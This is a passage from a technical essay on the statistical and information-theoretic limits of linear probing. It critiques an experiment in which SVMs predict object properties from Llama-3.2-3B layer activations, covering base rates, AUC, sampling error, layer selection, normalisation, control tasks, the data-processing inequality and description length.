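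## Statistical theory: what accuracy on 300 objects can show

In each fold of his first experiment, Bogdan trained SVMs on 250 objects and tested them on the other 50. Each object was represented by a vector of 3,072 numbers, the width of the residual stream in Llama-3.2-3B. With twelve times as many dimensions as training objects, a linear classifier can fit any labels, so its training accuracy is useless as evidence. Accuracy on held-out objects is informative, but it also depends on the base rate, which 300 objects were in the sample, how one picks the best layer and the scale of the activations.

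### Separating 250 points in 3,072 dimensions

There are 2ᴺ ways to give N objects yes/no labels. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition*, counted how many of them a linear boundary can reproduce. He assumed that the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. For a boundary with an offset in d dimensions, the count is

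2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)].

(Cover's basic formula stops at d − 1, because it covers boundaries through the origin. The offset acts as one more dimension.)

For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings put opposite corners in the same class, as in the earlier example that needed a radial kernel.

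When d is at least N − 1, the sum contains every term from (N−1 choose 0) to (N−1 choose N−1). These terms add up to 2ᴺ⁻¹, so the count is 2ᴺ, the total number of possible labellings. With 250 objects and 3,072 dimensions, a linear classifier can therefore reproduce all of the roughly 10⁷⁵ possible labellings. Half of all labellings would be impossible to fit only once there were 2d + 2 objects, which is 6,146 here.

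Requiring a score of exactly +1 or −1 on each training object gives 250 equations, w·xᵢ = yᵢ, in 3,072 unknowns. If the activation vectors are linearly independent, these equations have a solution for any labels, and w can still change in 2,822 independent directions without changing any training score. A linear classifier can therefore reach perfect training accuracy as easily on "has an even number of letters" or on coin flips as on "is edible".

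The SVM selects the solution with the widest margin from this huge set. The objects that determine this solution, called support vectors, are a few near the boundary in low dimensions but most of the objects in high dimensions. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) trained linear SVMs to separate 50 images that shared a visual concept from 50 random images, using activations from seven image-recognition models. Depending on the model, between 52% and 88% of the concept images and between 79% and almost 100% of the random images became support vectors. Those activations had between 100,000 and a million dimensions for 100 images, a far higher ratio than the Llama experiment's 3,072 dimensions for 250 objects, so the share of support vectors may be lower in the Llama experiment.

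When nearly every object is a support vector, the SVM's direction starts to resemble the difference between the average edible object and the average inedible one. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the two directions coincide under strong assumptions (both classes are Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, and every object is a support vector). In practice, their mean-based classifier was about as accurate as the SVM. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, both classified 98% of new images correctly.

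The SVM's directions were much less stable than its accuracy. When the researchers kept the concept and drew new random images, the SVM directions for that concept had an average similarity of 0.12 to 0.45, depending on the model, compared with 0.64 to 0.86 for the mean-based directions. Some of this instability may come from the fast, approximate SVM training. It is also consistent with the 2,822 spare directions, which allow many quite different weight vectors to classify about equally well, so high accuracy does not identify a unique "edible" direction.

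The difference of means also gives a rough idea of how dimension affects held-out accuracy. Suppose edible and inedible objects follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 in every direction and centres a distance Δ apart. A classifier built from the exact centres would be correct with probability Φ(Δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Δ = 4, that is 97.7%.

A real classifier has to estimate the centres, here from 125 objects of each kind. Each coordinate of the estimated difference then has an error with variance 2/125. Over d coordinates, the errors add up to a squared length of about 2d/125, and the expected accuracy on new objects falls to about

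Φ( (Δ²/2) / √(Δ² + 2d/125) ).

With d = 3,072, the squared length of the error is 49, compared with 16 for the true difference, and accuracy drops to 84%. If the activations varied in only 300 dimensions, accuracy would be 96%, even though the clouds would be the same distance apart.

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the effective number of dimensions is probably well below 3,072. If this number grows with depth because later layers add unrelated variation, estimation error alone could make accuracy fall after layer 7. A larger set of objects would help to test this. More training data shrinks estimation error, so if that error is the main cause of the fall, the accuracy gap between early and late layers should narrow as objects are added.

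### Base rates, balanced accuracy and AUC

Held-out accuracy has to be compared with the accuracy of giving every object the same answer. If 60 of the 300 objects are edible, always answering "no" is right for 240 of them, or 80%. A classifier with 88% accuracy is then only eight percentage points better than one that ignores the activations.

Accuracy also hides which kind of mistake a probe makes. Both probes in this invented example are right about 264 of the 300 objects:

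| Classifier | Edible objects found (of 60) | Inedible objects recognised (of 240) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 240 | 80% | 50% |
| Probe A | 36 | 228 | 88% | 77.5% |
| Probe B | 54 | 210 | 88% | 88.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of edible objects classified as edible and the share of inedible objects classified as inedible. For probe A, these shares are 60% and 95%, so its balanced accuracy is 77.5%. A constant guess gets 50% whatever the base rate, which makes balanced accuracy much easier to average over properties than plain accuracy. If probe A came from layer 12 and probe B from layer 5, a plot of plain accuracy would show no difference between the layers, although probe A misses 24 edible objects and probe B only six.

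Some of the difference between A and B could come from where each probe puts its threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen edible object scores higher than a randomly chosen inedible one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose two edible objects score 2.0 and 0.4, and three inedible ones score 0.7, −1 and −3. Of the six pairs of one edible and one inedible object, only 0.4 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Subtracting 2.5 from every score would make the probe classify every object as inedible and reduce its accuracy from 80% to 60%, but the AUC would not change.

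AUC is therefore a good measure for comparing layers when the offset b may be better placed at some layers than at others. In cross-validation, one should compute AUC within each fold and then average, because the scores come from six SVMs and may not be on the same scale.

AUC and balanced accuracy can rank layers differently from accuracy. Bogdan plots only accuracy for the object properties, so the peak at layers 2–7 may partly reflect better-placed SVM thresholds at those layers.

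### Sampling error

The 300 objects are a sample, and a different 300 would have produced somewhat different accuracies. If a probe has a true accuracy of p and the n test objects are independent draws, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy on 300 objects, that is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.0173,

or about 1.7 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 86.6% to 93.4%. For a single property, differences of one or two points between layers are therefore hard to interpret without a more careful comparison.

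Averaging over 20 properties reduces the error, but by how much depends on whether the probes tend to fail on the same objects. If the errors for different properties have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average over k properties is

1.73 × √( (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k ) points.

The result is 0.4 points with ρ = 0 and 1.0 points with ρ = 0.3. Some correlation seems likely because all 20 properties use the same 300 vectors. If the model represents a rare object poorly, or the tokenizer splits its name awkwardly, probes for several properties may misclassify the object.

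Adding objects would reduce the standard error more than adding properties. The Cambridge norms covered 638 concepts at publication, and using all of them would reduce the error from 1.0 to about 0.7 points. But the additional concepts have shorter lists of properties, so the labels would be more lopsided. With a correlation of 0.3, even infinitely many properties would leave a standard error of 1.73 × √0.3 = 0.95 points.

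Even these figures are a little optimistic. The formula treats the objects as independent, but the Cambridge group deliberately chose concepts similar to others in the set. If the probe misclassifies one kind of flower, it will probably misclassify the others too, so the 300 objects provide less information than 300 unrelated ones would.

### Comparing two layers

The standard errors above apply to one layer at a time. Comparing layer 5 with layer 12 needs a different calculation because both layers are scored on the same objects. An object that is hard to classify at one layer is usually hard at the other, and subtracting the two accuracies cancels this shared difficulty.

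Suppose the probe for "is edible" is right about 270 of the 300 objects at layer 5 (90%) and 261 at layer 12 (87%). If these results came from separate sets of objects, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 percentage points, so a difference of three points would be little reason to think layer 5 is better. When both layers are tested on the same objects, only the objects that the probe gets right at one layer and wrong at the other matter to the comparison. Suppose the probe is right about 12 objects only at layer 5 and 3 objects only at layer 12. If the layers were equally good, each of these 15 objects would be equally likely to favor either layer. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would then happen by chance about 3.5% of the time, so this would be moderate evidence that layer 5 is better. If the split were 30 to 21 instead, the accuracies would be the same, but a split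 at least that uneven would happen by chance about 26% of the time.

This is McNemar's test. It needs the individual predictions, so nobody can run it from a plotted curve.

To compare average accuracy over 20 properties at layers 5 and 12, one can count how many properties the probes got right for each object at layer 5, subtract the number they got right at layer 12, and divide by 20. The mean of these 300 differences is the difference in average accuracy, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √300. Because each object contributes one number, this standard error accounts for any correlation between properties without requiring a separate estimate of it.

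The accuracies in the six folds cannot be treated as independent measurements, because any two of the six training sets share 200 of their 250 objects. The SVMs therefore resemble each other far more than SVMs trained on fresh samples would. If the training objects happen to be unusually helpful, accuracy rises in all six folds, and the spread between folds does not reflect this. Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds has the same limitation, because it averages out luck in how the objects were divided but still uses the same 300 objects.

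McNemar's test does not fully solve this problem either, because it treats the trained probes as fixed and accounts only for variation in the test objects. Conclusions about the layers themselves must also account for how results vary with the training objects. Measuring that variation would require a second set of objects or at least repeated training on random subsets.

### The best of 28 layers

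The highest accuracy measured across the layers probably overstates that layer's true accuracy, because selecting the maximum favors layers whose sampling error happened to be positive. Suppose all 28 layers had the same true accuracy and independent sampling errors. The highest of 28 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 1.0 points for the 20-property average, the highest-scoring layer would appear about two points better than it really was, and the curve would have a peak even though the layers did not differ.

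In practice, the layers' errors are correlated, because every layer is tested on the same objects and most of the residual stream carries over from one layer to the next. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of r, each layer's error is the sum of a part shared by all the layers and a part of its own. The shared part moves the whole curve up or down, so it cannot affect which layer scores highest. The expected excess of the highest-scoring layer is then about 2.0 × √(1 − r) standard errors. With r = 0.8, that is 0.9 points rather than two.

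Errors in measured accuracy are probably more highly correlated between neighbouring layers than between distant ones. This shared noise can make the accuracy curve rise and fall smoothly over several layers, whereas independent noise would make it jagged. A smooth rise and fall is therefore weaker evidence of a real trend than it appears.

To handle the selection problem, Odonnat and colleagues treat the best location's accuracy as an upper bound. They call this location an "oracle" because finding it requires the test results. They also evaluated a fixed location for language models, the normalised vector that enters the feed-forward part at 60% of the model's depth. It achieved 86% of the oracle's average gain over the usual choice, the residual stream after the last layer. This test is not fully independent, as they acknowledge, because they chose the fixed location after seeing which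 locations did well.

A cleaner method would be to choose the layer using 150 of the objects and report its accuracy on the other 150, but with so few objects this loses a lot of precision. Nested cross-validation is less wasteful because it tests on all 300. In each of the six folds, a second cross-validation within the 250 training objects picks the best layer, which is then tested on the remaining 50. The resulting accuracy applies to the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and each layer is chosen without using the objects it is tested on.

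One can also estimate the uncertainty in the peak's location by drawing 300 objects at random with replacement many times, averaging the existing predictions for each draw, and recording which layer scores highest. (Retraining the SVMs on each draw would be a mistake unless all copies of an object went into the same fold.) If the highest-scoring layer was nearly always in layers 2–7, that would support Bogdan's range. His range is more cautious than naming a single layer, but without this analysis we don't know whether it is too narrow.

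### Activation scale and the penalty C

A fixed C has different effects at layers whose activations differ in scale, and a short derivation gives the size of the difference. Multiply every activation by s and write v = s·w. The scores w·(s·xᵢ) + b become v·xᵢ + b, so the constraints are the same as for the original activations with v in place of w. The quantity to minimise becomes

‖v‖²/(2s²) + C Σ ξᵢ,

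and multiplying it by s², which does not change where the minimum is, gives

½‖v‖² + s²C Σ ξᵢ.

Multiplying the activations by s therefore has the same effect as multiplying C by s², which explains the factor of 100 in the background section for activations ten times as large.

The SVM depends on the spread of the activations around their average. Adding the same vector to every object's activations has no effect, because the offset b can cancel it. Activations can therefore grow much longer without affecting the SVM, if most of the growth is common to all the objects.

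Because 250 points in 3,072 dimensions are always separable, the SVM has no margin violations once C is above some threshold, and raising C further changes nothing. In the four-object example from the background section, this threshold is 0.25, so with C = 1, halving all the activations would not change the boundary or the predictions. The risk is therefore mainly at layers with a small spread, where the effective C may fall below the threshold.

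At such a layer, an SVM trained on lopsided labels can put every object in the same class. Suppose there are 50 edible and 200 inedible training objects, and the activations are so small that the large weights needed to use them would add more to the SVM's objective than they would save in allowances. Training then keeps the weights w close to zero and mainly sets b. For b between −1 and 1, the allowances total 50(1 − b) + 200(1 + b) = 250 + 150b, which is lowest at b = −1. Every object therefore gets a score close to −1, and the probe classifies them all as inedible. Its accuracy is 80%, the base rate, even if edibility is perfectly separable in the activations.

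This could partly explain why Bogdan's accuracy starts low at the input embedding, if he used a linear kernel with a fixed C and did not rescale the activations. A radial kernel might have avoided the problem. By default, the Python library scikit-learn sets this kernel's γ in inverse proportion to the variance of the activations, so multiplying them all by s has no effect.

Activations generally grow with depth. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured the length of the residual stream vector in seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and found that it increased from layer to layer.

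To test whether a vector's length matters for probing, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on three inputs: the raw vector, the vector rescaled to length 1, and the length alone. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, probe scores on the raw and rescaled vectors differed by at most 0.9 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the smallest model, the largest difference was 0.4 points. Probes trained on length alone scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance.

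This is fairly reassuring, especially for the Llama models. At three-quarters of that small model's depth, the lengths of the vectors for the last token of a text varied by only about 6% around their average. Dividing each vector by its own length is therefore almost the same as dividing them all by one number. A probe with a fixed C could be sensitive to that rescaling, but it made hardly any difference. However, the probes used longer texts than "An apple" and different labels, and another type of probe with another penalty could be more sensitive.

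Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, ran a similar comparison on GPT-2, and the peak hardly moved. Their probes learn a linear map under which the distances between words match the distances in the sentence's grammatical tree, and the score is the share of the tree's links that the probe recovers. With raw activations, the score peaked at 0.7755, at the 16th point where they read the residual stream. With normalised activations, it peaked at 0.7741, at the 15th point, half a layer earlier. The scores differed by more than 0.015 only at the deepest points, where the raw activations grow sharply. A fall or rise in the last few layers, such as the final upturn in Bogdan's curves, is therefore more likely to depend on scaling than an early peak is.

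Odonnat and colleagues found a larger effect in a third comparison. Across layers in the nine language models they probed, the normalised vector going into the feed-forward part scored higher than the raw stream. At 60% of the depth of the three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the normalised vector averaged 61.1% over 24 text-classification tasks and the raw stream averaged 59.7%. In the one-billion-parameter version, the gap was about three percentage points.

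The results may conflict because the two kinds of normalisation change different things. Aparin and Gaintseva divided each vector by a single number, which keeps the proportions between its coordinates. A model's own normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, so it can shrink a few very large coordinates that would otherwise dominate the dot products. Odonnat and colleagues' comparison does not test scaling alone, because their raw vector already includes the feed-forward part's output and their normalised one does not. Their result still suggests that the relative scale of the coordinates matters more than the vector's overall length.

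The simplest precaution in a repeat of the Llama experiment would be to standardise each coordinate using the training objects and choose C separately at each layer by cross-validation within the training set. If the curve kept its shape, scaling could not explain it.

### Shuffled labels

In the shuffled-label tests that Bogdan later recommended, shuffling leaves the activations and the labels' base rate unchanged, but any connection between labels and activations is then due to chance. If m of M shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (m + 1)/(M + 1).

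A fair test of a peak compares it with the highest accuracy over all 28 layers in each shuffled run, because the shuffled peaks also benefit from choosing the best layer. For the average over 20 properties, it is better to shuffle whole rows of the label table, so that "apple" might receive all the properties of "hammer". This preserves the correlations between properties, which affect how much the average varies.

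The shuffled results also show what chance performance really is, which is not always the base rate. Suppose the probe answers "yes" for a share q of the objects, and its answers have nothing to do with the labels. With a base rate of 20%, its expected accuracy is

0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q.

Suppose 20% of the objects have a property. A classifier that ignores the layer's activations scores 80% if it always predicts "no", but its expected score is only 68% if it predicts "yes" at random 20% of the time. A classifier trained on a layer could therefore score 78%, less than a constant guess, even though the layer contains information about the property. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because its expected value under random guessing is 50%, however often the guess is "yes".

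Cross-validation can push chance performance below 50% for evenly split labels. In the most extreme case, 150 objects are edible, 150 are inedible, and each fold contains a single object. When the test object is edible, the training set has 149 edible and 150 inedible objects, so a classifier that predicts the more common label will predict "inedible". For an inedible object it predicts "edible", so it is wrong every time. With six folds the effect is much smaller, and keeping the same proportion of edible objects in every fold removes it.

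A shuffled-label test is easy to pass. It rules out only that the activations are unrelated to the labels, and few people would believe that of a language model's activations and edibility. Nearly every layer would probably pass, including those far from the peak.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to address a different concern, that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representation. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always have tag 7.

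The random tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. This works on the test sentences because common words also occur in the training sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may be accurate because it has memorised words.

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate at part-of-speech tagging than probes on its second, but those on the second layer were considerably more selective. The two measures therefore rank the layers in opposite order for how well they represent parts of speech, which directly challenges the practice of choosing a layer by accuracy alone.

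Their method would do much less for Bogdan's experiment, because each object occurs there only once and every test word is new to the probe. Suppose we give "apple" a random label, with a probability π of "yes". This label is independent of apple's activations, of the other objects' activations and of all the labels in the training set, which is everything that the probe has to go on. If the probe answers "yes" for a share q of the test objects, its expected accuracy on the control task is

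πq + (1 − π)(1 − q).

The formula depends on the layer only through q. On the control task, a very flexible probe that memorises all 250 training objects does no better than a simple one, because memorising the label of "hammer" doesn't help it predict the label of "apple". Control accuracy is therefore at chance, and selectivity reduces to accuracy above chance. For balanced accuracy, this means subtracting 50 points at every layer, which leaves the curve's shape and the layer where it peaks unchanged.

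Control tasks would become useful if each object appeared in several texts, such as "An apple" and "I saw an apple", and these were split between training and test folds. A probe could then learn an object's random label from one text and predict it for another, probably more easily at some layers than at others. Keeping all texts about an object in one fold prevents this and is simpler than running control tasks.

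Even when the controls work as intended, they cannot show whether a probe for "is edible" is really detecting fruits and vegetables. The control task gives each word its own random label, so words in a natural group, such as fruits, no longer share one.

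## Information theory: why accuracy can rise when no information is added

When a noun is a single token, the model's early layers mathematically cannot add information about the object it names. The later layers probably don't discard any either, at least in the usual technical sense of "information". This would be so even if a larger replication confirmed that accuracy rises from the input embedding to layers 2–7 and then falls, though that pattern would seem to suggest the opposite.

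### Four claims about a layer

"Layer 5 represents edibility" can mean at least four things:

- The information is present. Someone with the vector at layer 5 and unlimited computing power could tell whether the object is edible, or at least guess better than chance.
- The information is linearly accessible, so a linear probe can extract it.
- Layer 5 produced it, meaning that the layer's attention or feed-forward part made the property available in a form that did not exist before.
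- The model uses it when it predicts later text.

Above-chance accuracy on held-out objects is evidence that the information is present, because a probe cannot predict the labels of new objects from vectors unrelated to those labels. Low accuracy is much weaker evidence of absence, since the probe may be too simple or trained on too few objects. High accuracy with a linear kernel is also direct evidence that the information is linearly accessible. But accuracy at one layer does not show which layer produced the information, and a rise from one layer to the next is only suggestive. Testing whether the model uses the information requires intervening on the activations.

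### The data-processing inequality

Information theory defines presence without mentioning any probe. The entropy of a yes/no property T with base rate p is

H(T) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The entropy H(T) of a yes-or-no property T is 1 bit if half of the objects have the property and 0.72 bits if 20% do. The mutual information between T and an activation vector R is I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T | R) is the average uncertainty about T that remains once R is known.

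The data-processing inequality states that, for any function g,

I(T; g(R)) ≤ I(T; R).

Anyone who has R can compute g(R), so g(R) cannot reveal anything about T that R did not already determine.

In texts such as "The apple" and "The hammer", only the noun's own vector varies, so its value after each layer is a fixed function of its value before: xₗ₊₁ = Gₗ(xₗ). Applying the inequality at every step gives

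I(T; x₀) ≥ I(T; x₁) ≥ … ≥ I(T; x₂₇).

The input embedding x₀ therefore contains at least as much information about edibility as any later layer, yet Bogdan found that accuracy was low at x₀ and rose in later layers. The article in his texts can vary ("An apple", "A hammer"), but the noun determines it, so every later vector is still a function of x₀.

The embedding x₀ contains all the information about the label T. Each token has its own embedding, which identifies the noun, and the noun determines the label in the property norms. So I(T; x₀) = H(T), the maximum.

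Words split into several tokens are an exception if the probe uses only the last token. Suppose a tokenizer split both "apple" and "turtle" into pieces ending in "le". At layer 0, the last-token vectors for the two words would be identical, so no classifier could distinguish them. Attention could then add information from "app" or "turt" to the last-token vector at layer 1. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the layer 1 vector is computed from both tokens' vectors.

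Averaging the tokens, as the preprint describes, mostly removes the exception. The average of the embeddings for "app" and "le" is very unlikely to equal the average for another word, unless that word has the same pieces in another order. Information may still be hard to extract from the average with a linear probe. Joining fragments could therefore explain part of the early rise in accuracy, but with averaged vectors, it would do so mainly by making existing information easier to extract.

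### Whether deep layers lose the object

The inequality allows information to fall with depth. A layer could in principle map "apple" and "hammer" to the same vector, and then no probe could separate them. Individual parts of a transformer do merge some inputs. For example, normalisation gives almost the same output for a vector and twice that vector.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that whole models almost never give two different texts the same last-token vector. For any two different texts, the squared distance between these vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, which means that around every point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the parameters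 that gives the two texts different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability of giving both texts the same vector, and they show that a finite number of gradient-descent steps does not change this. The same argument covers a fixed prefix followed by one varying token, which is the "The apple" case.

They also searched for collisions in trained models by comparing the last-token vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end, compared with a collision threshold of 0.000001. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they took the ten texts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

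The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the theory to each layer separately and tested the effect of rounding in Llama 3 and Qwen models. There were no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits, concentrated in deeper layers. Distances between texts grew with depth, mainly because the vectors got longer. Separation was roughly stable across layers after rescaling for length, so the larger distances in deep layers don't mean that objects become easier to tell apart.

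This is consistent with the fact that the parts of a transformer map some different inputs to the same output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) states that language models are invertible for the token sequences they actually receive, though not for arbitrary input vectors.

For single-token nouns, then, the mutual information between the vector and edibility is almost certainly H(T) at every layer. The fall in accuracy after layer 7 does not show that the vector has stopped identifying the object, since one could in principle recover "apple" from the vector at layer 27 and look up whether apples are edible. Bogdan described the deep layers in the filler experiment as a lossy compression of earlier text, but by the same reasoning the information must still be present and only harder to access.

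But keeping two texts distinct preserves information only in a very weak sense. The theorem holds even if their vectors differ only in the third decimal place, and a probe trained on 250 objects may not be able to use such a small difference.

### Mutual information and usable information

Five years before the injectivity proof, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used the data-processing inequality to question whether probing made sense at all. They argued that if probing is meant to find out how much information a representation contains about a property, the natural quantity to estimate is I(T; R). A probe that assigns probability q(t | r) to each label gives a lower bound:

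I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H_q(T | R) is the average of −log₂ q(t | r) for the true labels. The better the probe predicts, the tighter the bound. So one should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, and there is no reason to prefer a linear one.

They then argue that if every text gets its own vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about a property as the text itself. They assumed that every text does, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved it for a different type of transformer. We know these amounts are equal without training a probe, so we would learn something about language from a perfect probe but nothing about the model.

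Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show why results from real probes can differ from what theory predicts for perfect ones. They estimated how much information BERT's vectors contain about parts of speech in 11 languages, training 50 neural-network probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In theory, BERT's vector for a word cannot contain less information than a static fastText vector, which depends only on the word. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the theoretically impossible results to limited training data. Even these flexible probes were partly measuring how hard the information was to extract, and the paper ends by recommending that researchers study "ease of extraction" instead of the amount of information.

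Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to define it. One first chooses a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers that output probabilities. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average value of −log₂ f(t | r) that any predictor f in the family can achieve, and H_V(T) is the lowest value without seeing R. The usable information is

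I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

If V contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, it is a precise version of linear accessibility.

Usable information can increase with processing, so it does not obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which leaves its mutual information with its topic unchanged but makes the topic far easier to predict for a reader without the key. A transformer layer can similarly make a property easier for a linear probe to predict without adding information about it.

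In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply directly to Pimentel and colleagues. They argue that if each sentence were assigned a unique whole number, the numbers would have as much mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors, but would be much less useful. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. This seems right for accuracy-by-layer curves, because mutual information would be the same at every layer and could not explain the peak. It also means that the peak depends on the family of probes, and accuracy with another family could peak at a different layer.

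Usable information is hard to estimate from few objects. Xu and colleagues derive an error bound for linear regression with restricted weights. With 250 objects, and with activations and labels of length at most 1, the bound is about 2.2 at 95% confidence. Usable information cannot exceed 0.5 when the labels are +1 and −1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at this sample size. Real errors may be much smaller, because the bound covers the worst case.

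### Exclusive-or: a toy case

A small example shows how a layer can raise a linear probe's accuracy from 75% to 100% without adding information. Each object has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and has the property if exactly one of them is 1 (the exclusive-or of the coordinates). Each of the four corners has the same large number of objects.

As in the earlier radial-kernel example, no line separates the classes. A separating line would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for the two corners with the property, and b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 for the other two. Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which contradicts it.

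Now suppose a layer adds a third coordinate, x₃ = x₁x₂. The score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − ½ separates the classes:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ = x₁x₂ | Has the property | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | −½ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | +½ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | +½ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no | −½ |

The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the layer, because x₃ is a function of x₁ and x₂. A feed-forward part could compute x₃ with one hidden unit that outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

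The best line without x₃ gets three of the four corners right, so its accuracy is 75%. But the usable information for logistic regression is zero, because the probabilities that minimise its loss are ½ at every corner. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding has high total information but low usable information. With x₃, logistic regression can give the correct labels probabilities arbitrarily close to 1, and usable information rises to the full bit.

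An SVM with a suitable kernel can separate the classes from the original coordinates. The polynomial kernel (x·x′ + 1)² works because its features implicitly include the product x₁x₂, and a radial kernel works too. In this example, accuracy would jump after the layer for a linear SVM and stay at 100% for an SVM with either kernel.

The early rise in accuracy that Bogdan found could have the same cause, if his SVMs were linear. Training SVMs with linear and radial kernels on the same activations would help test this. If accuracy rose over the first layers with the linear kernel but was already high at layer 0 with the radial one, the early layers would mainly be putting existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

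A rise in accuracy with both kernels would be harder to interpret, because a radial SVM could miss information that is present at layer 0. With 3,072 coordinates, there are about 4.7 million pairs whose product might matter, and 250 objects are far too few to identify the right pair without other clues.

Real models also change how easy information is to extract within a single layer. The gap that Odonnat and colleagues found at 60% of the depth of the three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was wider on a task with Italian legal texts. On that task, probe accuracy was 58.7% for the normalised vectors that enter the feed-forward part and 52.3% for the stream after it. The model computes both from the same vectors midway through the layer, so the difference probably lies in how easily a linear probe can extract the information.

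### Description length

Accuracy after training on 250 objects doesn't measure how quickly the probe learned. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) accounts for both. In its thought experiment, Alice knows the activations and the labels, Bob knows only the activations, and Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, a short message is enough.

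In their online code, Alice sends Bob the labels in blocks. She sends the first block uncompressed, at one bit per yes/no label. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its probabilities to compress the next block. A label that the probe gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits. They retrain after each block until Bob has all the labels.

The table applies this to an evenly split property of 300 objects, with invented costs for two layers.

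| Objects sent | Training objects | Bits at layer 5 | Bits at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 31–60 | 30 | 21 | 27 |
| 61–120 | 60 | 30 | 48 |
| 121–240 | 120 | 48 | 72 |
| 241–300 | 240 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | | 147 | 195 |

With 240 training objects, the probes predict equally well, so comparing their final accuracy might show no difference. Layer 5 still has the shorter code because its probe needed fewer examples to reach that level.

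Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send both the labels and the probe's weights, with the weights sent only as precisely as necessary. A property that requires a complicated probe therefore gets a long code even if the final accuracy is high.

They tested both codes on ELMo, using the part-of-speech task and the random-tag control task described earlier. At layer 0, their default probe was 93.7% accurate on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer represents the random tags better. But the online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Description length also ranked the layers more consistently across random seeds. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%), but it had the shorter code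 with all five seeds.

Measuring description length would be useful in the object-property experiment, but it has practical limits. ELMo's probes trained on about 950,000 words. With only 300 objects, the first few blocks are tiny and their code length depends heavily on which objects come first, so one would have to average over many random orders. A standard SVM outputs scores instead of probabilities, so logistic regression would be easier to use. Hewitt and colleagues point out that one still has to choose a family of probes. Description length measures accessibility better than accuracy does in some respects, but it doesn't identify the layer that made the information accessible.

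### Which layer did the work

The residual stream makes this hard to determine because it is a running total. If uₖ is the update from layer k, meaning its attention and feed-forward outputs together, a linear probe's score after l layers is

w·xₗ + b = w·x₀ + w·u₁ + w·u₂ + … + w·uₗ + b.

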